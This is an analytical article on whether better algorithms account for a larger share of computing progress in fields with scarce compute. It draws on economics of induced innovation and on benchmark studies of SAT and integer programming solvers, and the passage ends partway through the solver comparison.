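# Whether algorithms contribute most to progress where computing power is scarce

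## What an algorithmic share of progress is, and the scarcity hypothesis

Computer programs get better mainly because people run them on more computing power and find better algorithms, meaning procedures that get more out of the same computing power. A chess program may beat last year's version because it runs on a faster processor, because its programmer found a way to discard bad moves sooner, or both. Economists and computer scientists try to separate the two sources of progress, partly to forecast what will happen to a field when either slows down.

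Better algorithms account for half or more of the measured progress in some fields, while in others most of it comes from more computing power. One proposed explanation, the scarcity hypothesis, is that algorithm research yields the most, and people pursue it hardest, where little computing power is available. The data can appear to support this hypothesis even if it is false, because algorithms will account for a large share of progress in any field that gets little extra computing power, whatever its researchers do.

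### Grace's six fields

Much of the later work goes back to Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace gathered records from chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which search for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

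Other work attributes the larger share of progress to computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributes at least half of the improvement in each to computing power. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to scaling up compute. Grace's report also covers chess and Go, and its findings and those of the 2022 paper are both compatible with an even split between algorithms and computing power, so they disagree less about games than it seems.

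Grace estimated the algorithmic contribution by taking a field's overall progress and subtracting what faster hardware probably contributed. This method can be unreliable, as chess shows. The best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, where a gap in points corresponds to a probability of winning. Working out how much of that gain came from hardware requires knowing how many points a faster machine adds, and estimates in Grace's sources range from about 0 to 60 points per doubling of processor speed. One older estimate, taken at face value, implies roughly no software progress between 1978 and 1989, which Grace found implausible. Grace concluded only that the data are consistent with hardware supplying about half of the progress.

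In mixed integer programming, a kind of optimization where some quantities must be whole numbers, the solver developer Robert Bixby timed successive versions of one program on the same 1,852 problems, apparently on a single type of machine. Speed roughly doubled every year. That is faster than Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years that people use as a yardstick for hardware, so this field is above Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the processor time behind the records also grew about ten-thousand-fold, and Grace did not settle how much of the progress came from algorithms. For machine learning, the report gives accuracy records but does not divide the gains between algorithms and hardware. Grace's range is therefore based on fewer than six fields.

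Grace also acknowledged that the list favors fields with fast progress, because people notice an algorithmic problem when progress on it is unusually fast, and they write it up when they have a reason to. The physics figures, for example, come from a document arguing for more large-scale simulation. SAT solvers show the size of this bias. In competitions with a schedule fixed in advance, performance improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, whereas retrospective surveys, which used test problems picked afterwards, showed much faster gains. Grace advised treating many of the estimates as "optimistic rather than representative".

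A broader sample supports this. Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers and found that around half of the algorithm families had barely improved, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). For large problems, 43 percent of the families matched or beat Moore's law, according to MIT News. Sherry and Thompson compared guaranteed worst-case running times, which can differ considerably from times on a real machine. AI Impacts' web page *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats Grace's range with "low confidence", which seems about right, and has no update for anything since 2013.

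### From gains to shares

Comparing fields requires a common unit, usually computation. A *compute budget* is the amount of computation used in one run of a program or one training of a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or processor hours. Researchers can then measure an improvement in method by the extra budget the old method would have needed to produce the same gain.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the *compute-equivalent gain*. They developed it for techniques that improve an AI model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, but the recipe carries over to other methods:

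1. Run the old method, the *reference algorithm*, with a budget C and record its performance.
2. Run the improved method with the same budget C and record its better performance.
3. Find the budget C′ at which the old method would reach that better performance.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

If the old method needs five times the computation to match the new one, the gain is 5. Step 3 is the hard one in practice, because researchers may never have run the old method at the larger budget. They then extrapolate from a curve or settle for a lower bound.

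Now let A be the compute-equivalent gain over some period, and K the factor by which the compute budget grew in the same period. The two multiply. Someone with the new method and the new budget does as well as someone with the old method and A × K times the old budget. Because they multiply, their logarithms add, and the *algorithmic share* of progress is

s = ln A / (ln A + ln K)

The formula gives the same answer with any base of logarithm. With base 2, it gives the fraction of a field's doublings that came from algorithms. If we read Grace's range as a comparison of logarithms, it runs from a share of one third, when algorithmic gains are half as large as hardware gains, to a share of one half, when the two are equal.

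A field can have a larger algorithmic share of progress than another even if its algorithms improved less. Suppose that over some period, algorithms in Field 1 became 100 times more efficient and budgets grew 10-fold. Its share is 2/3, or 67 percent. In Field 2, algorithms became 10,000 times more efficient and budgets grew 10,000,000-fold, so its share is 4/11, or 36 percent. Field 1 has the larger share, although the efficiency gain in Field 2 was 100 times as large.

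Language models are a real case that resembles Field 2. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend to estimate that, between 2014 and 2023, the algorithmic gain was about 22,000-fold and training compute grew about a million-fold. The formula gives algorithms a 42 percent share, which is less than half even though a 22,000-fold gain would be enormous in most fields.

The formula treats A as one number, but the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the job. Suppose an old method needs N² steps to solve a problem of size N and a new one needs 1,000 × N. The new method is ten times slower at N = 100, ties at N = 1,000, and is a thousand times faster at N = 1,000,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes the gain as a function f(C), defined so that the new method with a computing budget of C/f(C) matches the old method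 with a budget of C. The gain is *scale-invariant* if f is the same at every budget and *scale-dependent* otherwise.

The size of an algorithmic gain also depends on the performance target. The gain looks small if old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, and enormous if a hard target may be out of their reach with any realistic amount of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the choice of target could shift one well-known rate of progress in image classification by around a factor of ten. A difference in algorithmic share between two fields therefore means little unless somebody has checked that the gains were measured at comparable compute budgets and targets.

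### Two kinds of growth in compute

K is also ambiguous. A computing budget can grow because machines got faster for the same money, or because somebody spent more money, linked up more machines or ran them for longer. The usual measure of the first is *hardware price-performance*, operations per second per dollar, which can improve for decades in a field where spending stays flat.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give figures for growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 25-fold. They multiply the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They also divide the 300,000-fold growth into Moore's law and the rest. At one doubling every two years,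 Moore's law accounts for a factor of 8 over six years, which leaves a factor of about 37,500 for higher spending and running more chips in parallel.

For the same algorithms over the same years, the algorithmic share depends entirely on which factor one calls K. It is 61 percent with K = 8 and 20 percent with K = 300,000.

Researchers differ in what they count as growth in computing. Grace subtracted the general pace of hardware improvement where possible. Ho and colleagues count all growth in training compute. Koch and colleagues, who ran old and new optimization software on old and new computers, count only the faster machine. Counting only hardware improvement for language models, with K set to nine years of Moore's law (a factor of roughly 23), raises their algorithmic share from 42 to 76 percent, which is above Grace's range. So some of the difference between fields comes from how researchers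 count growth in computing.

Growth in K is also partly an algorithmic achievement. Hernandez and Brown remark that how many chips can usefully work on one problem is a scientific question as well as a financial one. In the 2022 case studies, the half or more attributed to computing power implicitly includes the algorithmic changes needed to use it. This probably makes the share for algorithms look too low in fields that scaled up a great deal.

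The distinction between cheaper machines and bigger budgets also helps define scarcity. A *compute-scarce* field has small typical runs and budgets that grow little faster than hardware gets cheaper. A *compute-rich* field uses a large part of the biggest machines of its day, or has budgets that grow much faster than hardware gets cheaper. In the five fields of the 2022 case studies, computing power has grown by between 38 and 145 percent a year since 1990. Moore's law works out at about 41 percent a year, so growth roughly matched it in the slowest field and was much faster in the fastest.

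Frontier AI is currently the clearest compute-rich case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Increased spending accounts for a large part of that growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, reported that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were increasing their compute spending fourfold and threefold a year, respectively. Those company totals cover much more than single training runs, but they leave little doubt that spending is growing along with compute.

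### Three readings of the hypothesis

"Algorithms contribute most where compute is scarce" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The *arithmetic reading* is the least ambitious. A compute-scarce field has a small K, and a small K makes the share large for any given A. If Field 2 in the invented example had kept its algorithms but had only Field 1's growth in compute, its share would have been 80 percent instead of 36. Two fields can therefore have different shares even if their research is no different. The share can also change this way within one field over time. Ho and colleagues found that the relative contribution of algorithms to language models has shrunk, and they think the likeliest reason is that investment in compute outpaced algorithmic improvement. Their estimates give little sign that a slowdown in algorithmic research was the cause, since the rate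 of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall after the transformer appeared in 2017, and if anything rose slightly. The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. The arithmetic reading must be partly true, since it follows from the formula. Whether it explains everything is an open question, and answering it requires comparing A itself, per year, across fields instead of the share.

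According to the *incentive reading*, scarcity makes A larger, because people who cannot buy more compute put their effort into using less of it. Economists call this kind of effect induced innovation, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They suggest that AI researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because budgets were growing. If compute were scarce, researchers would have little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to check that they work. They might instead keep finding ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The argument appears in an appendix and is not backed by measurements.

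One reason to doubt the scarcity hypothesis is that Hernandez and Brown found fast algorithmic gains in image recognition, translation and games, which had all received large investments of researcher time, compute or both. Scarcity is therefore not necessary for fast algorithmic progress. But their sample included no fields short of these resources, so we can learn little from it about the effects of scarcity.

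The economist Robin Hanson offered a more direct challenge on the blog Overcoming Bias after seeing an early draft of Grace's report. Hanson found it odd that hardware, made by huge coordinated companies, and algorithms, made by many small artisans copying each other, should improve at similar rates. One explanation Hanson proposed is that decent ideas for algorithms are always plentiful but hard to explore on weak machines. Another is that people already know better algorithms whose overhead is too great for small hardware. Either way, more compute leads to better algorithms, so a compute-scarce field should have a *smaller* A. The incentive reading implies the opposite, so the two can be tested against each other. Hanson suggested one test based on the fact that gains in serial hardware had slowed while gains in parallel hardware had not. If Hanson is right, progress should also slow in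 serial algorithms but not in parallel ones.

On the *technology reading*, the gains from algorithms are largest at small scale, whatever anyone's motives. Some improvements may work this way. Ho and colleagues mention that particular tokenizers (the component that cuts text into pieces for a model) or training settings may lose their effect as models grow. If this were the general pattern, giving a compute-scarce field a thousand times more compute would shrink the advantage of the algorithms it already has. The incentive reading implies only that people would look less hard for new ones.

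Most of the early evidence is against the scarcity hypothesis. In Grace's SAT competition data, industrial and handcrafted problems that had at first taken under a second became 9 percent quicker to solve per year, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds became 24 percent quicker. Some of that gap may be noise, since a problem that happened to be solved quickly in one contest will tend to take longer in the next. Gundlach and colleagues, working with language models, got less than a tenfold gain in total from the techniques they tested at small scale, and they attribute most of the field's measured progress to gains that grow with the computing budget. But Cunningham and colleagues offer an explanation for this finding based on incentives. If researchers spent a decade looking for methods that work in large runs, the gains will show up in large runs, and measurements from that decade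 cannot show what a search aimed at small runs would have found.

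## Why scarce compute might direct research toward algorithms

The incentive reading treats compute as a costly input. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks proposed that when the price of one input rises relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, a theory known as *induced innovation*. For example, employers who face rising wages should want labor-saving machines.

Economists argued for a long time about how to fill a gap in the theory. A firm wants to lower its total cost, so a dollar saved on a cheap input is worth as much as a dollar saved on an expensive one. Firms can also respond to higher wages by buying more existing machines, which requires no invention.

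### The price effect and the market-size effect

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) models inventors as choosing which input to improve based on what they can earn. Two forces affect that choice.

The *price effect* directs invention toward scarce inputs. Goods that depend on a scarce input sell for more, so an invention that makes that input more productive earns more per unit. The *market-size effect* directs invention toward abundant inputs, because an inventor can sell to more users. For example, a better plow sells more units where there are more farmers.

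The balance depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If an input's relative price rises by 1 percent and firms cut their relative use of it by half a percent, σ is 0.5. Inputs are complements if σ is below one, meaning each is of little use without the other, and substitutes if σ is above one.

Let H and L be the amounts of two inputs, and let A_H and A_L be the efficiency with which people use them. In the baseline version of Acemoglu's model, with efficiencies held fixed, the profit from improving H relative to the profit from improving L is proportional to

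(H/L)^(−1/σ) × (H/L)

The first factor is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. Suppose H becomes four times scarcer relative to L:

- If σ = 0.5, the price effect multiplies the relative profit by 16 and the smaller market divides it by 4. Improving H now pays four times as well as before.
- If σ = 2, the price effect multiplies the relative profit by only 2 and the smaller market still divides it by 4. Improving H pays half as well.

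Inventors shift their effort until both directions are equally profitable, at which point A_H/A_L is proportional to (H/L)^(σ−1). The fourfold shortage therefore doubles the relative efficiency of the scarce input if σ = 0.5 and cuts it to a quarter if σ = 2. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel. So research augments the scarce input when σ is below one and the abundant input when σ is above one.

Research can make one input more valuable by augmenting another. Acemoglu's lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* define *weak equilibrium bias* as the tendency of research, when an input becomes more abundant, to raise that input's relative marginal product, meaning what one more unit of it adds to output compared with one more unit of another input. When the inputs are complements, research does this by augmenting the scarce one. If a company has many drivers and few trucks, getting more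 trips out of each truck makes the drivers more useful.

The bias can also be *strong*, meaning that research responds so much to a growing supply of an input that the input becomes relatively more valuable. In the baseline model this requires σ above 2. Frontier AI looks a little like this, since companies have kept spending more on compute as it became more plentiful. But investors' expectations about AI could produce the same pattern without directed research.

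### Evidence from farms and energy

In agriculture, the United States had plenty of land and few farm workers, while Japan had the reverse. *Factor Prices and Technical Change in Agricultural Development* (Hayami and Ruttan) compared the two countries between 1880 and 1960. Farm output more than tripled in both, growing 1.5 percent a year in the United States and 1.6 percent in Japan. Output per worker grew 2.4 percent a year in the United States and 1.9 percent in Japan. American innovation was mainly mechanical, which let each worker farm more land, while Japanese innovation was mainly biological, such as better seeds, which raised yields.

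Each country's inventions saved the input that limited its production, as Hicks would have expected. In Acemoglu's terms, this is consistent with an elasticity of substitution below one between land and labor. But two countries are a small sample, and they differed in much besides land and labor. Agricultural economists later added four more countries to the comparison.

Productivity figures alone don't reliably show the direction of research. According to a table in *Technical Change and Innovation in Agriculture*, Japanese output per worker grew by 2.1 percent a year from 1880 to 1920 and output per unit of land by only 1.2 percent, even though land was the scarce input. Later, labor became scarce too. Farm labor in Japan shrank by 2.5 percent a year from 1955 to 1965 and by 3.7 percent a year from 1965 to 1980, while output per worker, which had not grown between 1935 and 1955, grew by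 6.0 and 4.9 percent a year. Some of that growth, which looks like induced innovation, came simply from fewer workers sharing nearly the same land.

Counting inventions is a more direct test. Popp (1999), in the working paper *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, collected American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 groups of energy technology, half concerning energy supply, such as solar power, and half concerning demand, such as reusing waste heat from factories. For each year, Popp calculated each group's share of all successful domestic patent applications. Raw counts would have been misleading because the total number of these applications fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985.

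Patenting jumped in most of the groups during the energy crises of the 1970s. It also followed current energy prices more closely than past ones, so inventors seem to have reacted quickly. The published version (Popp 2002, *American Economic Review*) found that energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge both had strongly significant positive effects on innovation.

Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of the groups had already peaked in the late 1970s. Popp suspected diminishing returns, with inventors using up the easier ideas first. Fading political support is an unlikely explanation, because government support for energy research was at its highest when patenting fell. Popp used patent citations to measure how useful old inventions were to new inventors, and found that ignoring this usefulness makes the effect of prices look smaller than it is. If compute resembles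 energy, a long shortage might produce a burst of compute-saving ideas that fades before the shortage ends.

Popp's test uses shares, so it can detect inventors moving from one subject to another but not whether high prices lead to more invention in total. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied air conditioners in old Sears catalogues and concluded that energy prices affected the direction of innovation for many products but not its rate. A change of direction would be enough for the scarcity hypothesis, as long as the extra work on saving compute succeeds.

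### What sign to expect for compute

To apply Acemoglu's model, let H be compute and L be everything else that goes into a program, such as data, programmers' time and expert knowledge. Scarce compute should encourage research into using it better if σ is below one, and discourage it if σ is above one. The theory does not determine which case holds, and σ probably differs between fields.

In weather forecasting, observations and the compute to process them look like complements, because a large increase in one is of limited use without the other. In handwriting recognition, programmers' work and compute may be closer to substitutes, because programmers can write rules by hand or let a program learn from examples using more compute. A handwriting recognition team with little compute might therefore work on better tools for writing rules rather than on compute-saving methods.

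This example also shows a problem with testing the theory. A hand-written rule that reduces the computation a program needs counts as an improvement to another input in Acemoglu's model, but as an algorithmic gain in the accounting used to calculate an algorithmic share. A large measured gain in a compute-scarce field is therefore compatible with either value of σ.

A field is usually called compute-scarce because its individual runs are small, but the market-size effect depends on the total computation done by all users of a method. A program that a hundred thousand companies run on ordinary computers has a large market even if each company has a small budget. In that case, the price effect and the market-size effect might both encourage research into saving compute. The result would look like evidence for the scarcity hypothesis, but much of the incentive would come from the number of users.

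Changes over time are hard to explain with Hicks's simpler theory. Cunningham and colleagues note that compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not. By Hicks's reasoning, researchers everywhere should have been losing interest in saving compute for decades. Yet algorithms kept improving in many fields. One explanation is that σ is above one, so cheaper compute made compute-saving methods more valuable by increasing the amount of computation they apply to. Another is that researchers kept finding good ideas regardless of prices.

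A second, separate elasticity applies to researchers and compute in the research process. If testing an idea takes a lot of compute, a shortage can slow the search for compute-saving methods even when everybody wants them. Attempts to estimate this elasticity for AI have been inconclusive.

### Two models of algorithms and compute

Cunningham and colleagues describe two formulas that lead to very different conclusions about a field whose compute stops growing. In both, C is an index of AI capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms.

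The conventional formula is C = A·T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is compute. Doubling A doubles C at any scale of compute, so this is the scale-invariant case. Researchers observe C and T and calculate A as C/T, so A includes every improvement that compute does not explain. Economists estimate a country's technological progress in the same way, as the growth that labor and capital do not explain.

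The other formula is C = min(A, T)·T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Cunningham and colleagues offer it as an extreme case of algorithms that need large runs. Better algorithms raise capability in proportion while A is below T. Above that point, there is too little compute to make use of further improvements.

Start with T = 100 and A = 1,000, then raise each of them tenfold separately:

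| | T | A | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Better algorithms | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| More compute | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the conventional formula, a tenfold increase in algorithms has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. Under the other formula, the better algorithms add nothing, while tenfold more compute raises capability 100-fold, because the larger run can also use existing algorithms that the smaller run could not. If compute stays at 100, capability can never exceed T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms get.

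The two formulas also show how someone could measure algorithmic progress where there was none. Suppose the second formula is true, but a researcher believes the first. When T is 100, the researcher calculates A as 10,000/100 = 100. When T reaches 1,000, the same calculation gives 1,000. Algorithms seem to have improved tenfold and the algorithmic share comes out at 50 percent, although nobody has invented anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a milder form of this error with language models, where people can mistake an older method's growing advantage for a series of new methods.

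The second formula counts against the scarcity hypothesis. Where A is already above T, better algorithms add nothing, and only more compute helps. Algorithm research has its full effect where T is above A, meaning that compute is plentiful relative to ideas. Real fields presumably fall somewhere between the two formulas.

However, neither formula accounts for researchers choosing what kind of algorithm to look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers made such a choice, developing large-scale methods because compute was growing. They support this by imagining a world where people already know which designs would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use them efficiently. We don't live in that world, possibly because people short of compute would work on methods for small runs instead.

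Let B stand for improvements that help equally at every scale, and extend the second formula to C = min(A, T)·B·T. At T = 100 and A = 1,000, doubling A still has no effect, but doubling B doubles capability. A laboratory that expects to stay at T = 100 should therefore work only on B. One that expects to reach T = 10,000 also has a reason to work on A, because A will start to limit capability once T passes 1,000. Each laboratory would end up with algorithms suited to its own computing budget.

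How much the first laboratory could achieve depends on how many type B improvements remain to be found, and neither incentives nor prices determine that. Cunningham and colleagues leave directed technical change to future work. The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with limited access to advanced chips, points the other way, because it gained most from improvements that work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

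Forethought thinks that the importance of scale could move forecasts for a world with constant compute in either direction. Past gains depended on growing training runs, which suggests that progress would be slower than before. But each increase in compute may also "unlock" a new pool of possible algorithms. If compute stopped growing at a very high level, researchers might find a large unexplored pool, and the past rate of progress would be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

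### Why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates

In several well-known fields, algorithms and hardware improve at roughly the same speed, which induced innovation gives no particular reason to expect. Hanson, who raised this puzzle in 2013, noted that hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, halving in price about every two years. He estimated that the growth rate of algorithms was well within a factor of two of that. Few other technologies have improved nearly as fast, so a shared cause seemed likely.

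Hanson considered several explanations for why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates. Both are digital, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Engineers in both fields use software tools, but people who describe their work give those tools little credit. Better algorithms might be driving hardware progress unnoticed, though Hanson had not heard it described that way. Hanson favored the explanation that hardware drives algorithms, and concluded that governments should subsidize hardware research over algorithm research, because the gains in algorithms will come anyway, only a little later.

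Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insights, insights that become usable on bigger machines, and experiments. If progress came from theoretical insights, which do not depend on compute, the similar rates of hardware and algorithmic progress would be a coincidence. In the other two cases, progress in hardware causes progress in algorithms. Epoch AI therefore considers compute the most important factor overall, but calls this conclusion speculative and recommends adopting it only tentatively.

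If algorithmic progress depends mainly on insight, a field with small computing budgets should improve its algorithms about as fast as any other field with similar talent. Algorithms would then account for a larger share of its progress only because compute contributed less, and scarcity would have no effect on research.

If insights have to wait for bigger machines, as Hanson supposed, a compute-scarce field should improve its algorithms more slowly. In the limiting case, C = min(A, T)·T, measured algorithmic progress exactly equals growth in compute as long as A is above T, so the formula reproduces Hanson's coincidence without any new ideas. Forethought adds that larger runs make methods whose benefit grows with compute easier to discover. A method worth a factor of 3 today can lose to a well-tuned older method, but one worth a factor of 100 will win even if the researcher implements it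 badly.

Scarce compute has a less obvious effect on experiments, because the number a field can run depends on its total compute divided by the size of each one. With a million processor hours for research, a field can try 100,000 ideas if a typical run takes 10 hours, but only 10 if it takes 100,000 hours, unless small tests reliably predict what happens in large runs. A field with small runs could therefore be a very good place to look for better algorithms, even if its researchers have no special motive to save compute. It would lose this advantage if its total compute were also small. Discussions of the scarcity hypothesis rarely separate small runs from small total compute, although the first increases the number of experiments a field can run and the second reduces it.

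There may also be less of a coincidence to explain than Hanson thought. Algorithms and hardware could both depend on something else, such as how quickly researchers learn from one another or how fast the economy grows, though other technologies would presumably share that cause and have not improved as fast. Selection is a more serious problem, because Hanson drew the comparison from a draft of Grace's report, which was biased toward fast progress. Every algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's broader sample had access to the same hardware gains, so if hardware drove algorithms automatically, far fewer families should have failed to improve. Some improvements may still require bigger machines, but people also have to find them.

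## SAT and integer programming solvers: old code on new machines, new code on old ones

Because many old solvers still run, researchers can separate the effects of algorithms and hardware fairly directly. They can run 20-year-old code on a new computer, run new code on a 20-year-old computer, and compare the results. Grace, by contrast, had to estimate what faster computers contributed and subtract it from total progress.

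### How SAT solvers learn from conflicts

A SAT formula consists of conditions, called clauses, on true-or-false variables. A solver must satisfy every clause or prove that this is impossible. Take these three clauses:

1. (not a) or (not b) or c
2. (not a) or (not b) or d
3. (not c) or (not d)

Suppose these clauses are part of a larger formula. A solver guesses that a is true, then guesses values for three unrelated variables x, y and z, then guesses that b is true. Clause 1 now requires c to be true and clause 2 requires d to be true, which breaks clause 3. A typical solver of the early 1990s would undo its latest guess, make b false and continue. Each time it changed x, y or z, it could guess b again and hit the same conflict, up to eight times in all.

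Newer solvers work out that the conflict arose because a and b cannot both be true. They add this as a fourth clause, (not a) or (not b), and jump back to the point where they guessed a. The new clause makes b false at once, whatever the values of x, y and z. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, first appeared in the solver Grasp in 1996, and the solver Chaff made it fast on large formulas in 2001. On formulas from hardware checking with tens of thousands of variables, it was up to a hundred times faster than any other approach, according to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023).

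### The time-leap experiment

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, asked whether new solvers on an old computer would beat old solvers on a new one. The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999, running at 467 MHz with 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, from 2019, had Intel Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz and 128 GB of memory. The test set contained 200 formulas, which other researchers had sampled from SAT competitions to get a spread of difficulty. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per formula. This is how many formulas each one solved:

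| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of new solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. If we count a formula as solved when any solver in the group solved it, the two groups tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. In the 2023 article, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues cite the same experiment as confirming that algorithmic progress "dominates", but a narrow lead and a tie don't support so strong a claim.

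Better algorithms solved 41 more formulas on the old, slow computer and 111 more on the new, fast one. This counts against the technology reading of the scarcity hypothesis, in which algorithms help most when there is little compute. The experiment also included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style without hardware tricks, so comparing them isolates the effect of the method. His basic solver without clause learning solved 6 formulas on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his version with clause learning solved 31 and 98.

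The number of formulas solved is a poor measure of progress, though. It depends on how many formulas are slightly too hard for the solvers, and converting it into a compute-equivalent gain would require running the old solvers for much longer. So the experiment shows that algorithms and hardware were of similar importance, but not what share of the progress came from algorithms.

"Hardware" also has a narrow meaning here. Fichte and colleagues left out parallel solvers because old computers could not run many processes at once, and they gave every solver the same 900 seconds. The hardware gains therefore came only from the speed of a single machine, with no increase in budget. Letting the 2019 researchers use a thousand processors would have answered a different question, closer to what happened in frontier AI.

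### The SAT Museum and the missing breakthrough

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) took a simpler approach. They collected past competition winners, repaired the code so that modern compilers would accept it, and ran all the solvers on the same 2016 processors, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The table gives some results from an extended version, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024). The first column of results uses the 400 formulas of the 2022 competition, and the second uses 5,355 formulas from two decades of competitions.

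| Solver | Solved of 400 | Solved of 5,355 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997 version) | 7 | 795 |
| Limmat (2002) | 49 | 1,409 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 147 | 2,700 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 205 | 3,470 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 237 | 3,570 |
| Kissat (2020) | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 284 | 3,953 |

Every row uses the same hardware, so the whole difference comes from the programs. For the same reason, the results do not show how much algorithms matter relative to hardware.

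Biere and colleagues were responding to a claim, which they attribute to Grasp's creators, Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades. The two sides disagree less than it seems. The SAT Museum shows steady gains, with jumps every three to five years. One came in the mid-2000s, when solvers began simplifying formulas before searching, and another around 2016, when they began alternating between a search mode suited to satisfiable formulas and one suited to unsatisfiable ones. No advance since 2002 looks comparable to the arrival of clause learning, but the number of formulas solved in the 2022 set still nearly doubled between the 2006 and 2021 solvers. Gradual gains add as much to the algorithmic share of progress as a single breakthrough of the same total size.

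Some evidence supports Sakallah and Marques-Silva. Marques-Silva and two co-authors tested recent competition winners inside programs that call a SAT solver many times on slightly different formulas. They found no improvement over MiniSat on one optimization task, except in two families of problems. A later study of another repeated-call task found a large improvement, so the gains probably depend on how people use the solver.

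Biere and colleagues, who wrote The SAT Museum, all compete in the SAT competitions or help run them, and they admit that showing newer solvers to be better serves their interests. Developers also tune each solver on formulas from earlier competitions. To guard against this, The SAT Museum includes tests on sets as old as 2002, which recent developers are unlikely to have tuned for, and these show the same general trend. The 2023 results are less reassuring. That year's winner solved 285 of the 400 new formulas, against 232 for the 2022 winner, but it solved fewer of the 2022 formulas, 272 against 281. Entrants submit many of the formulas themselves, and Biere and colleagues ask whether this favors techniques that several teams are working on at the same time.

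Biere and colleagues also called the time-leap experiment "bogus" because it did not check the solvers' answers. On one formula that has no solution, zChaff returned "satisfiable" within a tenth of a second, and Grasp made the same mistake. They found nine formulas with conflicting answers among the old solvers on the new computer, and seven among the new solvers on another old computer, leaving aside formulas that only zChaff had solved. They wrote that correcting the errors makes the new solvers look much better, but gave no corrected totals. If they are right, algorithms come out ahead instead of tying at 124.

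### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best value of some total, such as the lowest cost of a delivery plan, within limits that can all be written as simple sums. Mixed integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers. Companies use both for scheduling, production and energy planning.

The best-known figure in the debate about algorithms and hardware comes from this field. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president by a council of science advisers, repeated an observation by the optimization expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, so the algorithmic share is 61 percent on a logarithmic scale.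 The figure concerns a single model, and the 82 years must be an estimate, since nobody ran a solver for that long.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues provide much better evidence in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). They compared three commercial solvers from around 2001 with their successors from around 2020, using each generation's fastest result on each problem because no single solver is best at everything. They measured the effect of algorithms by running both generations on the same modern desktop computer, and the effect of hardware by running unchanged old code on that computer and on a Pentium III.

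The hardware made the old code about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made linear programming about 9 times faster and mixed integer programming about 50 times faster, so the combined speedups were roughly 180 and 1,000. The next table adds an earlier result by Robert Bixby, quoted by Koch and colleagues, that credits machines and algorithms with a factor of about 1,000 each. The last column shows the algorithmic share, calculated with the formula.

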